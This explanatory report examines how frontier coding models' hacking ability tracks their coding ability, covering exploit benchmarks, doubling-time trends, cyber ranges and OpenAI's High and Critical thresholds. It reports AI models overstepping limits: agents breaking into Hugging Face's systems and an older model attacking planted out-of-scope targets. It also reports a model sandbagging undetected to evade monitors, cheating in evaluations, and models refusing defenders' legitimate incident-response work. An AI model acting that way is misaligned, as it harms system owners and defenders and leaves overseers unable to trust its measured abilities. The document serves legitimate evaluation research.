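# Assessing cyber capability and security risk together in frontier coding models

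## Cyber capability, cyber risk and what it means to assess them together

Language models that write software now also open files, run commands, read error messages and try again, much as a programmer does. Models with these skills have turned out to be good at finding and exploiting security flaws. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a contestant proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, scored 76% three months later. OpenAI, which developed both models, expected scores to keep rising.

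Cyber capability is a model's ability to find, exploit or fix security flaws, measured with its safeguards (the developer's limits on misuse and unauthorised action) turned off. Cyber risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that capability could cause. Much of it depends on facts outside the model, such as who has access and how well the targets are defended. Joint assessment means judging capability and risk in one test or one decision instead of separately. People use the phrase for several practices, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

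### From a flaw to an exploit

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its makers never intended. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built mostly on publicly catalogued flaws, follows one such mistake through three stages. The mistake was in a function that reads compressed data in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The function handled errors badly, so under certain conditions PHP could write data past the end of the memory it had reserved.

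The first step is security analysis, which means noticing the mistake and explaining what type of flaw it is, what causes it and which component it affects. This is code review, in which the reader works through a large body of unfamiliar code, follows a value from one function to the next and asks what happens when a call fails. The resulting explanation contains nothing that anyone could run against a server.

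A proof of concept then shows that the flaw is real and that an input can reach it. For the PHP flaw, it only has to crash the program under a memory sanitizer, a debugging tool that reports illegal use of memory. Such a crash gives an attacker no control. As in reproducing a bug report, the work consists of building the program, getting the tools running, constructing an input, and adjusting it after reading the crash report.

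An exploit turns the flaw into an unauthorised effect. The public exploit for the PHP flaw opens a remote shell, which lets its user type commands on somebody else's server. Getting from a crash to a shell usually takes many failed attempts, and the person or model has to debug each one while keeping track of an overall plan. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI called this persistence, a model's ability to work for extended periods, "the forcing function" behind the company's warning. Exploit writing also draws on specialist knowledge that many good web developers lack, such as how a program arranges its memory and what protections the operating system adds. Everyday programming therefore overlaps almost completely with analysis but less with exploit writing.

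Many possible flaws never lead to a working exploit. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to a small group of vetted customers. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, citing OpenAI's own analysis, reports that an automated research system OpenAI built around the model flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduced 1,724 of them and produced 948 working exploits, about 41% of the candidates. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and for which no fix exists.

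The boundary between proof of concept and exploit is blurry. Some proofs of concept only trigger a crash, while others, such as a working command injection, already do what an attacker wants. Saebo and colleagues note that public repositories use the two terms inconsistently, so a developer's announcement that a model "produced a proof of concept" may not make clear how close the result is to a working exploit.

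### Dual use

Suppose a maintainer has just fixed the PHP flaw. To check the fix, she needs an input that crashes the old version but not the new one. An attacker who has read the published fix wants the same input, because it is a first step into any server that hasn't been updated. The two may type identical requests. This is what dual use means in cybersecurity, and OpenAI accepts that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

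The two people differ in who they are, whose system they mean to test and whether its owner has agreed. The request need not contain any of this, and anyone can claim to have a client's permission. Even a finished exploit has legitimate users, since companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. Whether a model should write exploits, and for whom, is a policy choice on which two careful parties disagree. Saebo and colleagues hold that every safety-aligned model should refuse to write exploits, while OpenAI offers exploit development to approved customers through an access tier called Daybreak Red.

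Models that refuse too much can hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face's defenders asked leading commercial models for help with the response, but the models refused critical parts of the work. Saebo and colleagues recount that the defenders then switched to open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so its developer no longer controls its use, and attackers can switch to one too.

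Developers usually respond with trusted access, which gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of a model. The standard release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, refuses to write any proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI acknowledged that such limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own weaknesses, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

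### Capability, propensity, safeguards and residual risk

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" levels of cybersecurity capability. The Axios headline that day was about "high" cybersecurity risk. Confusing capability with risk is a small and very common mistake. People tend to confuse four different things in this way, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

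Capability is what the model can do if nothing holds it back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, testers use a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", its strongest settings and the best available harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since somebody may build a better harness later. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. Testing with reduced safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing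 of cyber risks".

Propensity is how often a model takes a harmful or unauthorised action that it is able to take. After the July break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models were tested without their production safeguards. Astra is much better at developing exploits, so in this test propensity fell while capability rose. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, in a simulation, and a model that ignores one kind of target may still attack another kind that nobody has thought to test.

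Safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, account checks and restricted access. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates don't measure what either model could do if it complied. Refusals often come from filters outside the model, and removing those filters leaves its ability intact. When Saebo and colleagues tested seven models with private parameters, the provider's content filters or an automatic switch to another model accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals.

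Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and benchmark scores don't measure it directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk of cyber offence in terms of lower barriers to entry for attackers and greater impact from their attacks. Both depend on who is attacking and who is defending. Matin told Axios that the brute-force attacks that long-running models make possible "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. If he is right, the same capability is a nuisance to a bank with analysts working overnight but a serious threat to a clinic where nobody reads the logs.

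### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's release decisions refer to two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For cybersecurity the Preparedness Framework defines them like this:

- High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so by automating whole operations, from start to finish, against reasonably hardened targets. Or it may automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.
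- Critical: the model, equipped with tools, can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems in the real world, with no human intervening. Or, given nothing more than a high-level goal, it can devise novel attack strategies and carry them out end to end against hardened targets.

A hardened target is one whose owners have configured it to resist attack. The two definitions reflect a general distinction between High abilities, which make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical abilities, which open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

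A model is rated High or Critical based on what it can do. Neither definition mentions refusals or access. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards both during development and before release, and OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's rule therefore allows a Critical model to be released with adequate safeguards, contrary to Axios's 2025 description of Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release. OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated Critical, in September 2026.

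How a model is classified depends heavily on how one reads words such as "reasonably" and "many". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects that High requires automation, although AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. The objection is fair, because a model that made every competent intruder several times faster would be dangerous, yet a strict reader of the definition could still place it below High. OpenAI's December 2025 explanation is looser and partly meets the objection, because it counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. It also counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which brings High rather close to Critical. Critical has no such ambiguity, because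 OpenAI repeated the framework's conditions for it almost verbatim in August and September 2026.

The definitions may change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. In November it was still using both labels, rating GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High.

### Three meanings of "together"

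In its loosest sense, joint assessment means reporting coding and cyber gains side by side. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra showed significant advances "in agentic coding and cybersecurity". Agentic coding is programming work that a model carries out over many steps with tools. Reports like this can show that both abilities improved in the same model, but they don't establish whether one improvement caused the other, and they contain nothing about risk.

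A stricter practice is to score ability and refusal in one test. Saebo and colleagues count how often a model both accepts a risky request and completes it correctly, and they do the same for safe requests. Both scores are needed because a model can score zero on the risky requests either by refusing them or by failing at them, and a model that refuses everything would look safe on those requests but be useless to a defender.

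The third practice is to measure capability and risk separately and consider them together only when making a decision. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, with an estimate of the residual risk. The panel weighs these alongside the risk that other developers' models already pose, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A person can therefore consistently oppose testing capability and risk together while insisting that decisions take both into account.

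Opponents of joint testing argue that evaluators should first measure capability alone, with safeguards off, and then assess how well the safeguards limit it. Safeguards can fail, and a score that mixes ability with refusal may hide what an attacker would gain if they did.

Choosing between these positions requires evidence on three questions. The first is whether a model that improves at coding and computer use also improves at attack, or whether a developer can have one without the other. Benchmark results over time help answer this. The second is whether risk rises with capability. Benchmarks help much less here, because access, propensity and the state of defences could each matter more, so the evidence has to come from incidents and misuse in the field. The third, and the hardest to settle, is whether joint assessment changes outcomes. Answering it means working out whether a developer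 who assessed capability and risk separately would have released a different model, or released it to different people, and whether more harm would have resulted.

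## Whether coding ability and hacking ability rise together

Since late 2024, the length of coding tasks that the best AI models can finish has doubled about every four months, and the length of hacking tasks about every five or six. These figures are the main evidence for coupling, the tendency of cyber capability to rise when coding and computer-use ability rises. They are good evidence that the two have risen together so far, but much weaker evidence that they must rise together.

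### How researchers fit a time horizon

Both figures come from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

Suppose evaluators have a few hundred hacking tasks. They first work out how long each one takes a human expert, either by timing people or by asking experts for an estimate. Then they run the model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Success usually falls as the human time rises, so they fit an S-shaped curve through the results:

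p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k), which makes it a quarter of the 50% horizon when k is 1.

Researchers estimate the trend by taking the models that were the best when released, plotting the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit that Peters founded, did this for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the endpoints as 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a 360-fold increase,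 or about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months. Lyptus's fitted line gives a doubling time of 9.8 months.

Errors in the human times matter less if they are consistent. If experts overestimate every task by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress looks faster than it is. This second kind of error is a real worry because few people have the patience to be timed on long tasks.

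### Comparing the doubling times

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, maintains its own set of self-contained cyber tasks, which cover skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares its results with METR's software series, using an 80% success rate for both.

| Series | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
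|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Cyber | To November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, as AISI reads them | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus, long trend | Cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, recent trend | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months |

A doubling time of 4.2 months means roughly a sevenfold increase in a year, and 4.7 months means nearly sixfold. This difference is within the noise. When AISI removed single models from its cyber series, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, and the software figure falls inside that range. These data are therefore not enough to tell which of the two skills is improving faster.

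The cyber estimate has also been unstable. AISI cut it from 8 months to 4.7 within one winter. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI doesn't yet know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend.

Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series barely shortens the doubling time, from 4.2 months to 4.0, but the model was well above trend on AISI's cyber tasks. This could mean that its hacking improved more than its programming, which would count against tight coupling. However, AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its cyber horizon is little more than a guess, with a very large upper error bar. I wouldn't be surprised if the gap looked quite different on a longer suite.

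Both cyber series also rest on limited data about how long the tasks take humans. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Lyptus drew on 10 professional security practitioners for its 291 tasks, according to Peters's report to funders, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

A model's horizon depends heavily on how many tokens (the small chunks of text it reads and writes) evaluators let it use. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus measured, horizons would take about ten months to grow that much. AISI caps its runs at 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In AISI's simulated network attacks, recent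 models gained the most from larger token budgets, so a fixed cap probably hides some of the recent growth.

Time horizons from different studies shouldn't be plotted on one chart. Peters's first study gave the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate. Comparing that with Lyptus's three hours in early 2026 would imply a doubling every seven weeks, which no series supports. The first study allowed each model only one attempt, a limitation Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending cyber task horizons*. Its growth rate is more useful than its absolute horizon. Peters found that the horizon for hacking doubled about every five months, when METR's figure for software was about seven.

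Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag exercises. The higher score came from a coding model, which also fits the idea that coding and hacking ability rise together. But a percentage can't be turned into a doubling time without knowing how hard the exercises were, and models may have seen published exercises during training. Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security, keeps its own tasks private to avoid such exposure, as its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains.

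### One generation to the next

Trends across many models don't show what changes between one model and its successor. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same tests, so the two are easy to compare. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the successors to both.

Two of the tests concern ordinary computer work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model a command line and tasks that include software engineering and system configuration, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer environment. OpenAI ran its offline part and gave partial credit.

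The other two benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, test exploitation. In ExploitGym, a model must turn known flaws into working exploits that run the attacker's code on the target, inside a controlled environment. In ExploitBench, it must develop a known flaw in V8, the component of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that ExploitBench supplies the flaw, its patch, the vulnerable and fixed programs and debugging tools. Neither benchmark requires the model to find a flaw itself.

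| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | +20.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | +6.9 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% | +21.5 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | +12.1 |

The scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, and OpenAI ran both exploitation tests without production safeguards. Every score rose, but the increases are hard to compare across rows because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Both models still score far higher on ExploitBench, probably because it adds up the abilities a model demonstrates over five attempts at each flaw.

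Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and Sol solved 34.

Astra may have scored 100% on old flaws because it remembered the answers, a possibility OpenAI also raised. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and recalled a different, known one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, after Astra's training data ended on 30 April. Astra scored 39.0% on the new flaws. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% once OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of turns that had held it back. Memory of particular flaws can't explain the gap between the two models. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much memory helped it before, because the new version counts only full code execution,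 which some of its flaws may not allow.

The coding results are less consistent than the table suggests. On DeepSWE, another coding test in OpenAI's announcement, Astra and Sol scored almost the same, at 74.1% and 72.7%. But DeepSWE doesn't separate current models very well. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on it, level with the best models, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench. Relying on DeepSWE alone would therefore make it look as if hacking ability had risen sharply while coding ability had barely changed.

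Astra also improved a lot at long tasks that use tools. Its score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Writing exploits also takes persistence, so hacking ability may rise more with persistence on long computer tasks than with the ability to write good code. One pair of models can't establish this, and Astra's biggest gains were in abstract reasoning and reading sheet music, which suggests a broader improvement. But persistence would explain why Terminal-Bench scores moved with exploitation scores and DeepSWE scores didn't.

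### Why parallel trends don't prove a shared cause

Any two things that grow steadily over the same years will correlate. The length of software tasks that models can complete would correlate almost perfectly with any price that rose steadily through 2025 and 2026. A connection between coding and hacking ability is more plausible, but at least three different explanations would produce the same two trends.

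One possible explanation for coding and hacking ability rising together is that coding practice directly improves hacking, because a model that can follow a value through unfamiliar code can also see where a check is missing. Another is that both skills depend on something more general, such as reasoning or the ability to recover from errors. Developers may also train for both at once. OpenAI, for example, sells models for security work, so it has a commercial reason to teach them security. In that case, the two abilities would rise together because developers chose to train both, and a developer could choose not to.

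Research with human participants shows that people can do difficult offensive work without a specialised hacking model of the kind sold to security teams. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available models have made complex tasks accessible to "anyone who can install Claude Code", Anthropic's general coding tool. Novices and fairly technical people using 2025 chatbots had failed at some of those tasks. The research doesn't show what Anthropic included in the training of the models behind the tool.

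A standard way to separate direct links from general ability is the partial correlation. Let c be models' coding scores, x their exploitation scores and g a measure of general ability, and let r(c,x) be the ordinary correlation between coding and exploitation. Then the correlation that remains after controlling for g is:

r(c,x|g) = [r(c,x) − r(c,g) × r(x,g)] / √([1 − r(c,g)²] × [1 − r(x,g)²])

One predicts each model's coding and exploitation scores from its general ability, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are positively correlated across models. If they are, models that are unusually good at coding for their general level are also unusually good at hacking, and extra training in code probably brings extra hacking skill. If the errors are unrelated, a developer might be able to improve coding further without adding to the hacking skill that comes with general ability.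 Even then, making the model smarter overall would raise both skills.

The formula needs far more models than exist. OpenAI's announcement gives scores for five models on both Terminal-Bench and ExploitGym, and a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitGym | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 42.4% | 61.2 |
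| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 30.3% | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 30.4% | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 28.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 22.0% | 63.1 |

The ordinary correlation between coding and exploitation in this table is 0.34. Controlling for the general index raises it to 0.62. That is too low to establish a direct link, because with five models a partial correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Leaving out Astra changes the ordinary correlation to −0.36 and the partial correlation to −0.99. Replacing Terminal-Bench with DeepSWE lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.34 to 0.19.

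Adding more models would help less than one might expect, because some are closely related. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, don't count as two independent observations. General indices also tend to include coding tests, so controlling for such an index removes part of what one is trying to measure.

The individual rows are more informative than the coefficients. Claude Opus 5 beats Sol at Terminal-Bench by 15 points and at OSWorld by 4.5 points, yet Sol beats it on ExploitGym, on ExploitBench (78.5% against 70%) and on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code (55.9% against 12.5%). This suggests that skill at coding and computer use doesn't fully determine hacking ability, but the results could also reflect how the models were tested. A refusal counts as a failure, so any safeguards still active on Opus 5 would have lowered its scores. For ExploitGym,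 OpenAI took the Fable figures from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, presumably to avoid this problem. The harness may also suit one company's models better than another's. Still, coding and hacking ability seem closely related within one developer's series of models and rather loosely related between developers.

Cyber capability consists of several skills, and a model can learn an attacker's individual skills before it can combine them in a longer attack. On short cyber tasks, an open-weight model tested by AISI performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released three months earlier.

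### Models that OpenAI trained for security work

Training experiments are better evidence than correlations because someone deliberately changes one thing. OpenAI has adapted a general model for security work three times, and both models in each pair have scores on ExploitGym.

| General model | Score | Cyber version | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | 13.55 |
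| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | 6.1 |

The GPT-5.5 figures, which come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, aren't comparable with the others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, even though GPT-5.6-Cyber's score is 32.1% and GPT-5.5-Cyber's is 39.5%. The same announcement mentions a new internal implementation of the test, which must be harder than the earlier one. The scores for the two newer cyber versions come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI removed the test's six-hour time limit for Sol and Astra and says this made little difference.

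Specialised training clearly helps, but moving to the next general model helped more. Moving from Sol to Astra added 12.1 points, twice what OpenAI gained by turning Astra into GPT-6 Cyber. Astra also scores ten points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous generation's specialist. If OpenAI had never built GPT-5.6-Cyber, its customers would still have had a better exploit writer within a month, at least if they could use Astra without its safeguards. This is the section's best evidence that general improvement raises coding and hacking ability together. However, outsiders don't know how much security material went into Astra's training, so the improvement may be less general than it seems.

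Specialisation also lowered some scores. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at finding new flaws and judging their severity, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A developer can evidently raise or lower particular security skills slightly without changing all of them.

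Some of the apparent difference in skill in these comparisons is a difference in willingness to attempt the tasks. OpenAI trained its cyber models to refuse less often, and it also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its user sets. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench. Astra refused them all, even through Daybreak Blue, an access tier with looser safeguards for approved defenders. Both models produced results on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, where GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses and Astra found 32%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra was willing to attempt.

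The largest recorded difference is in the Linux work, where GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits and Sol produced 166 on the same testing system. GPT-6 Cyber is from a newer generation and also had specialised training, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

### Taking hacking ability out of a coding model

All three experiments added security skill to a model that could already program, but a developer who wants a safe coding assistant needs a model that can program and can't hack. The developer could try data filtering, which leaves security material out of the training data, or unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it performs badly on a chosen subject.

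Removing hacking knowledge from a coding model requires deciding what counts as hacking knowledge. Detailed write-ups of exploits and techniques for defeating an operating system's protections are easy to classify, since few web developers would need them. Knowing how to recognise a flaw is harder to classify, because ordinary engineers need that too. In August 2026 OpenAI described a flaw in V8 in which the software wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers. An engineer who can't see why that check matters can't fix the flaw, and may well introduce another. A model that had lost this knowledge would be worse at coding and probably less secure to rely on.

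Astra succeeded on flaws from mid-2026, after its training data ended, so it can apply what it learned to new cases rather than only recall known exploits. The published scores don't show whether it learned its techniques from old exploit write-ups or worked them out from a general understanding of how programs use memory. Filtering the write-ups out of its training data would greatly weaken its skill in the first case but do little in the second.

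A convincing trial would have to report how far both exploitation and ordinary coding scores fell in the same model. The exploitation test should use a good harness and let the model look things up, because an attacker would do both. For an open-weight model, it should also include an attempt to train the skill back in. A large drop in ExploitGym scores with almost no change in Terminal-Bench scores would be strong evidence that hacking ability can be reduced with little loss of coding ability.

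OpenAI has already separated a model's ability to carry out attacks from its willingness to do so. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol score less than two points apart on ExploitGym. But on OpenAI's internal test of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol completed 1.5%.

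## Simulated attacks on networks and hardened software

ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether a model can turn one known flaw into a working exploit. To break into a company, an intruder also has to work out which machines exist, steal a login, use it to reach another machine, and keep going for hours without losing track of the plan. To see whether a model can do all this alone, evaluators put it in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks.

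AISI started with adapted capture-the-flag exercises, then moved to its own cyber ranges because the exercises were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Monitoring has proved hard to add. In mid-2026, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

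### How evaluators run a range test

The evaluators build a network of virtual machines and place the model on one of them, with a harness that runs its commands and returns the output. The model may have to break into the network first, or it may start inside, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment. Security testers call the second setup assumed compromise, and they often choose it because they expect an attacker to get in eventually.

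The model then gets a goal. In one AISI test that OpenAI describes, the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. It also listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. Evaluators can make the same range easier by adding hints about the route.

The model then works until it reaches the goal, gives up, or runs out of tokens or time. Failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model can't reach the goal, since recent models achieve much more with a larger one.

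Scoring is usually pass or fail, depending on whether the model submits the right flag. If the range is a fixed chain of steps, evaluators can also record how far each failed run got. They need to check even successful runs for cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluators repeat the test because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

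P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. So for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, an unreliable model is nearly as useful as a reliable one. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one attempt, with a 30% chance of success.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control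 system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap as large as 6 against 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs don't establish it. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because no earlier model had finished that range.

Neither range shows whether a model can get past people who are trying to stop it. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones on a network with no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out. According to the same article, AISI believes that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

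Suppose a model gets one try at each step of a 32-step range and completes each step with probability q. It then finishes the range with probability q^32. At 90% per step it finishes only 3% of the time, at 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. A small gain in general reliability, from 96.3% to 98.4% per step, would double the success rate without any new hacking knowledge. Real steps aren't independent and a model can usually retry, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they help explain why models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

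The designers of The Last Ones also planted every weakness along the route, so a model that finishes it has shown only that it can follow a long route prepared in advance.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models solved a range with no planted route. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, shortly before its release in November.

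Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is its outermost security boundary, so control of one forest shouldn't give control of another. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists other protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine.

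The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Failures on a range like this are hard to interpret because it may be unsolvable, but a success is more impressive than one on The Last Ones because nobody had laid out a route in advance.

Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. It had network access but no login for any of the company's domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and it had to prove success by submitting the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the domain's built-in administrator. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this hash as a reusable credential and adds that AISI gave the models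 the objective without any hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
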